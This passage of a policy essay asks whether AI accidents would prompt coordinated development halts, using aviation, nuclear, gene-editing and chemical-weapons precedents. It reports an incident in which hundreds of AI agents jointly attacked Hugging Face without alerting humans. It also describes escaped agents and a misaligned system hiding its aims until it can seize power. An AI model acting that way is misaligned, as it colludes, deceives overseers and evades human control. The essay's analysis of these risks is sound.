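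Signatories can also cheat. If one of the four secretly resumes training, the other three will want to be released from the agreement. Releasing them immediately would keep them from falling behind, but one company's cheating, or a false rumour of it, could then end the halt in a day. If they had to give sixty days' notice, they could send in the auditor and press the fourth company to stop again before anyone else restarted.

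## How accidents have led to restrictions on other technologies

Companies and governments have often restricted profitable technologies after accidents, sometimes in dozens of countries within days and without a prior agreement. That history is the best reason to doubt that AI deployment will simply continue after serious incidents. Like AI developers and states, those companies and governments had rivals, disagreed about the evidence and stood to lose money, but many of them still stopped deploying the technology.

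### Corrective feedback loops

Carlsmith makes much of this case himself. He doubts that warning shots from weak systems will be enough, but he finds it plausible that people will also contain many of the worse failures that follow, such as deployed systems that steal money or seize infrastructure. Each serious incident could lead companies to recall products, legislators to pass laws and governments to negotiate agreements, so developers would build the next system under different conditions. Carlsmith calls these responses corrective feedback loops. He thinks a frightening enough failure could bring "extreme and globally-coordinated responses". Governments might, for instance, ban whole categories of automated system, which few would consider in calmer times.

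If he is right, an accident may remove the incentives that kept developers going. In the two-developer example, a large enough penalty made both developers halt, and an accident can create such a penalty. After an accident, a politician who would have lost votes by restricting a popular industry may lose more by leaving it alone. Developers who refuse to halt after one incident may still agree to halt after a third.

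Carlsmith notes that people have held back from several technologies that he would have expected them to pursue, based on a simple look at incentives. He says that in 1950 he would have predicted more proliferation and use of nuclear weapons by 2021 than occurred. He concludes that corrective measures, together with continued technical work, "could well be enough to avert catastrophe".

### How focusing events change policy

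Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for an event that suddenly forces a problem onto the public agenda. The term comes from John Kingdon, who studied how the US Congress came to act on health care and transport. He found that problems, proposed solutions and the political mood mostly develop separately. A new policy becomes possible when someone brings all three together during a short "window of opportunity", and a disaster can open that window.

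Kingdon also applied the term "focusing event" to powerful symbols and to policymakers' personal experiences. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) limits it to events that happen at a particular time and place. Birkland defines a potential focusing event as one that is rare and harmful, affects a specific community, and becomes known to officials and the public at the same time. An incident that a laboratory keeps to itself for months does not meet that definition.

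Because the window for passing legislation closes quickly, the policies that pass are often ones that people already wanted. Congress passed the Patriot Act within weeks of the September 11 attacks, and conservatives had wanted many of its provisions for years. The official commission on the attacks did not report until 2004. After a serious AI incident, legislators would probably turn to a proposal that was already drafted and had supporters, so advocates of a halt have good reason to draft one early.

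Birkland warns that a focusing event does not guarantee any change in policy. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) tested for a link between disasters and policy change in 85 countries. Governments had rated their own progress on 22 measures for reducing disaster risk between 2007 and 2015. About three-quarters reported some improvement, but countries with more frequent or more severe disasters generally improved no more than the rest, and if anything slightly less.

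This result counts against the idea that enough suffering automatically produces reform. It is weaker evidence about accidents with technology, because regulators can ban or shut down a technology, which they can't do with an earthquake, and the public can blame a company. Governments may also have rated themselves too generously, which weakens the evidence further.

Birkland now thinks focusing events can produce more explanations for a problem, though he once thought they made its causes clearer. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down without any visible damage outside the plant. The nuclear industry presented the accident as a success, arguing that the plant's layers of safety equipment had worked. An AI company whose agents escaped but hurt nobody could likewise argue that its safeguards had worked.

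### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. A faulty sensor had caused new flight-control software, MCAS, to keep pushing the aircraft's nose down. About a week later, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reminded pilots how to respond to such a fault, but it let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing redesigned the software.

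According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, written by the committee's Democratic majority staff, the FAA estimated in December 2018 that, without a fix, the MAX could have more than 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing over 2,900 people. The agency expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019.

The decision to wait is easier to understand given the short-term risk that the estimate implied. It assumed 15 crashes over 30 years in an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft, or about one per 9,600 aircraft-years of service. A fleet of 350 would accumulate about 200 aircraft-years in seven months, which implies roughly a 2% chance of another crash before the fix. But the FAA had assumed that 99 out of 100 pilots would react correctly. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and had called the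 result "catastrophic". The House Transportation Committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared this result with the FAA.

In February 2019 a senior FAA official described the Lion Air crash to members of Congress as a "one-off", much as OpenAI later described the Hugging Face attack as an outlier. On 10 March a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed, this time in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of the planes between the two crashes.

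China grounded its 96 MAX aircraft on 11 March, and Indonesia followed the same day. Britain, the European Union, Australia, India and Singapore acted on 12 March. That evening the FAA still said it had "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". It ordered the grounding on 13 March, and within five days every MAX in the world was out of service. The FAA did not let the aircraft return until November 2020.

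Fifty-nine airlines had little to gain from continuing to fly the MAX. They could use other aircraft on many of the same routes. Flying the MAX would have frightened passengers, and they could not have flown it in countries that had closed their airspace to it. A country that grounded the MAX also protected people in its own airspace immediately, whatever other countries did, so China had no need to wait for the United States.

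A country that halts its own AI developers gets much less protection, because systems running elsewhere can still reach its computers through the internet. European regulators could ban the sale of an American model, but the model could still break into a European hospital's network from an American data centre.

The MAX case also supports some of the worries about AI. Airlines kept flying the aircraft after the first crash, and the United States, where it was built, was among the last countries to ground it after the second. A ban on using a dangerous product also does not by itself stop its maker from producing more, and Boeing kept building the MAX until January 2020 even though airlines could not fly it.

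### Nuclear power

Nuclear accidents brought restrictions that lasted longer but were far less uniform. Chernobyl's fourth reactor exploded on 26 April 1986 and spread radiation across Europe. Swissinfo notes that Italy closed its plants in the late 1980s. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan shut down all 54 of its reactors, and only 14 had restarted before 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *New PM, restarts, ongoing cleanup on 15th anniversary of Fukushima accident* (2026). Germany shut down its last three reactors in 2023.

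Other countries kept using nuclear power. *More countries are turning to nuclear power* (Leicester, Corbet and Bonaparte, 2026) reports that France gets nearly 70% of its electricity from 57 reactors, and China has 61 reactors and nearly 40 more under construction. Russia still runs eight reactors of the Chernobyl type, which it has modified to correct the design flaw that contributed to the explosion.

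A country that continued with nuclear power gained electricity and depended less on imported fuel. Its neighbours did not have to do the same, since Germany could burn coal and gas or build wind farms while France ran its reactors. Germany still faced some danger from an accident across the border, but closing its own plants removed the nearest source of risk. Each country could therefore make its own choice, and policies varied from one country to another.

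European restraint on nuclear power has weakened as wars in Ukraine and the Middle East have made imported fuel less secure. Belgium has repealed the law that required its reactors to close, and European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called Europe's retreat from nuclear power a "strategic mistake". Governments that restricted AI after an accident might also change their minds if a rival began to gain large economic or military benefits from its AI systems.

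Accidents may also contribute less to restrictions than people think. Birkland cites research by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who found that the US nuclear industry had lost its political protection and that the civilian nuclear option was effectively dead by 1974. That was five years before the accident at Three Mile Island, which many people believe ended the growth of nuclear power in the United States. An accident can speed up a decline that has already begun, but an industry with growing sales and strong government support, as AI has in 2026, may be much harder to stop.

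Fear can also lead to too much restriction. Carlsmith thinks the reductions in nuclear power were plausibly harmful on balance. The nuclear case supports the prediction that people will act after an accident, but it also gives them a reason to hesitate after the next one.

### Gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Because such changes affect the germline, the children can pass them on to their descendants. Scientists around the world, including many in China, condemned the experiment, and in 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

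Restraint held even though many laboratories had the skill to imitate him. A clinic that copied him would have gained mainly fame and fees, and would have risked prosecution. Most couples who feared passing on a genetic disease could have doctors screen their embryos instead. The editing was also unreliable, so a government that banned it gave up little. Rival states gained no military or economic advantage by allowing it.

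The restraint is now harder to maintain because the technology is improving. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) reported in June on researchers using a newer technique that may make it possible to engineer embryos. Stein's *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (2026) describes a New York startup, Origin Genomics, that aims to show that the benefits of correcting disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks.

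Garfinkel expects that people will not keep pursuing a technology that keeps failing, which fits the years after 2018 well. A method that cures inherited diseases and usually works would be much more tempting to use. If the ban holds once such a method exists, that will be better evidence for restraint over AI than anything that happened while the method was crude.

### Chemical weapons

The case of chemical weapons is the closest of these to a military rivalry. Gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, and in 1925 states agreed in the Geneva Protocol not to use it in war, though they could still make and store it. Carlsmith mentions that armies seem to have used chemical weapons less in combat during the Second World War. Germany had developed nerve agents, against which the Allies had little defence, but never used them on the battlefield.

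All the major powers could have used gas, but they had little to gain from it because troops had masks, the wind could carry gas back, and the enemy could retaliate with its own. Explosives were usually a good substitute. States broke the rule against gas mostly when victims could not respond in kind. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Japan used it in China. Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s and killed thousands of Kurdish civilians with it in Halabja in 1988.

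The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, bans the production and possession of chemical weapons as well as their use, and it lets international inspectors visit civilian chemical plants. By 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, but international investigators found that its government later used chemical weapons again.

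The treaty shows that rival states can accept inspections of an industry with many peaceful uses. But states did not agree to it until more than seventy years after the first large gas attacks, and by then most armies had decided they could do without the weapons.

### What the successful cases have in common

| | Could people agree on the cause? | Was there a good substitute? | Were there few producers? | Was there little strategic gain from continuing? |
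|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Largely, after the second crash | Yes, other airliners | Yes, one | Yes |
| Nuclear power | Broadly, though not its lessons | Partly, at a cost | Few reactor builders, many users | Partly, because of energy security |
| Germline editing | Yes | Often, embryo screening | No | Yes, so far |
| Chemical weapons | Usually, though governments denied attacks | Yes, other weapons | No | Yes, if the enemy could retaliate |
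| Frontier AI in 2026 | Not fully | Partly, older models | Yes | No |

Frontier AI is clearly easier to restrict in one respect, because a few companies in two countries build nearly all of the most capable systems. But germline editing and chemical weapons show that restraint can last even with many possible producers if none of them has much to gain. Having few producers helps less if each expects a large reward for continuing.

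A company that withdrew its newest model after an incident could offer customers the previous one, which would still do most of their work. But the older model would not satisfy a developer or government that wanted the new one because it was better than a rival's.

Investigators could also establish who was responsible for the July attack, which made it easier to assign blame. People still disagreed about why the agents acted as they did and whether the fault was widespread. The two MAX crashes settled a similar dispute because the same model had failed in the same way twice within five months. Kingdon observed that a second event soon after the first suggests a trend, even if the first can look like a fluke on its own.

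Harm that happens all at once attracts more attention too. Birkland notes that aircraft crashes alarm people more than car crashes because many people die in one place, even though flying is safer. Many small losses caused by AI systems might do more damage than a single dramatic attack and still lead to less regulation.

These cases also make restraint look more common than it is. Restrictions are easier to remember than accidents that led to nothing, and Carlsmith was looking for examples of technologies that people had limited. Cars kept killing large numbers of people every year while governments gradually made them safer, and no country halted their use. The cases therefore show that strong restrictions are possible, but we can learn little from them about how often accidents lead to such restrictions.

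### The alignment tax and the speed of progress

Carlsmith gives two further reasons to doubt that corrective feedback will be enough for AI. The first is the alignment tax, or what a developer gives up by building a system more safely. After an incident, one country might require the safer method by law, or cautious companies might adopt it voluntarily. Without strong coordination, the developers that used it would fall behind. People using safe AI systems to defend themselves against unsafe ones would have the same disadvantage.

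Suppose a safer training method set a developer back by 3.6 months. At the doubling time METR reported in November, its systems could complete tasks only half as long as a rival's systems could if the rival skipped the method. The rival would keep this advantage as long as both improved at the same rate. By contrast, Boeing could change the MAX's software and retrain pilots without making the aircraft much worse than an Airbus.

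Developers can still adopt safety measures that make their systems more expensive or less useful if every competitor has to adopt them too. Safety rules have made nuclear plants more expensive, but a plant that ignored them could not legally sell electricity in the same country. Research could also reduce these disadvantages. If the safest system were also the most useful, developers would adopt it even without an agreement, and incidents would speed up the change.

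Carlsmith also worries that rapid progress gives people less time to learn from failures and correct them. He grants that some decisions are quick. The worldwide grounding of the MAX, for example, was complete eight days after the second crash. The repair took much longer, and the FAA kept the MAX grounded for 20 months. If METR's trend held, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete would grow about fiftyfold in that time. Only a halt that covered every developer would prevent much of that growth.

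Because AI advances quickly, a second accident could also involve a more capable system than the first. The 737 MAX that crashed in Ethiopia was no more dangerous than the one that had crashed in Indonesia. If the same amount of time passed while developers waited for a second AI incident to confirm the first, the length of tasks the newest systems can complete could more than double. Each AI failure may therefore be harder to contain than the last, which would leave people less time to learn than a series of equally severe failures would.

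A system that hid its aims would give no warning. Carlsmith suggests that it might behave well long after deployment and seek power only when other misaligned systems had disrupted society enough to improve its chances. People responding to the earlier incidents would have had no reason to suspect it.

### Competition as a check on misbehaviour

Although competition has mostly appeared so far as an obstacle to restraint, Leopold Aschenbrenner thought it would make correction easier. Aschenbrenner, whom Open Philanthropy asked to review Carlsmith's report, described himself as less steeped in the AI debate and later worked on AI safety at OpenAI. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner (2021) argued that human society already consists of badly behaved individuals, companies and nations that keep one another in check. He gave China and Amazon as examples of powerful bodies that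 do not share everyone's goals but still cannot do whatever they like.

He expected the same to be true of AI. A system that began to misbehave would face many other capable systems, including ones built to defend computer networks, and he thought it would be fairly easy to tell one system to fight another. American and Chinese military systems, for instance, would have orders to oppose each other. In his view, a takeover would require either one system improving itself very rapidly or many different systems deceiving people in the same way.

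In his replies to Aschenbrenner, Carlsmith points out that humans constantly compete with one another, yet chimpanzees have no power over the outcome. AI systems could likewise keep each other in check without giving people any say. Their faults might also be correlated, because if nobody knows how to align such systems, every developer will build misaligned ones. And to defeat a rogue system, people might have to give their own unreliable system more resources and freedom.

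The July attack gives each of them some support. Hugging Face used Chinese models to defend itself, so AI from other developers helped the victim. But hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together, and although at least one refused to join, METR found none that alerted a human. Those agents came from a single company, so we can learn little from them about whether rival companies' systems would expose or oppose one another.

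Aschenbrenner's argument concerns whether people can defeat a dangerous system once it is running, so even if he is right, it does not show that developers will halt together. Developers might all carry on after an incident and still avoid catastrophe because their systems restrained one another. A joint halt might weaken this defence if it stopped work on protective systems but not on a rogue one. Competition could also help contain a rogue system while pushing developers to deploy more systems that might go rogue.

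In one of Aschenbrenner's scenarios, a particularly frightening warning shot leads to a moratorium, and people use narrower AI systems to work on alignment until it is safe to continue. Carlsmith agrees that early systems could help in this way but calls a global moratorium "a big coordination ask". The system behind the warning shot would have to be dangerous enough to make governments stop a very profitable and strategically important industry, but not dangerous enough to take power. He suspects that few systems would fall within that range.

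Other technologies give some reason to think that the range of accidents serious enough to prompt restrictions, but not serious enough to endanger humanity, is wider than he fears. Governments grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes that killed 346 people. But they grounded only that model and let the rest of the airline industry keep flying.
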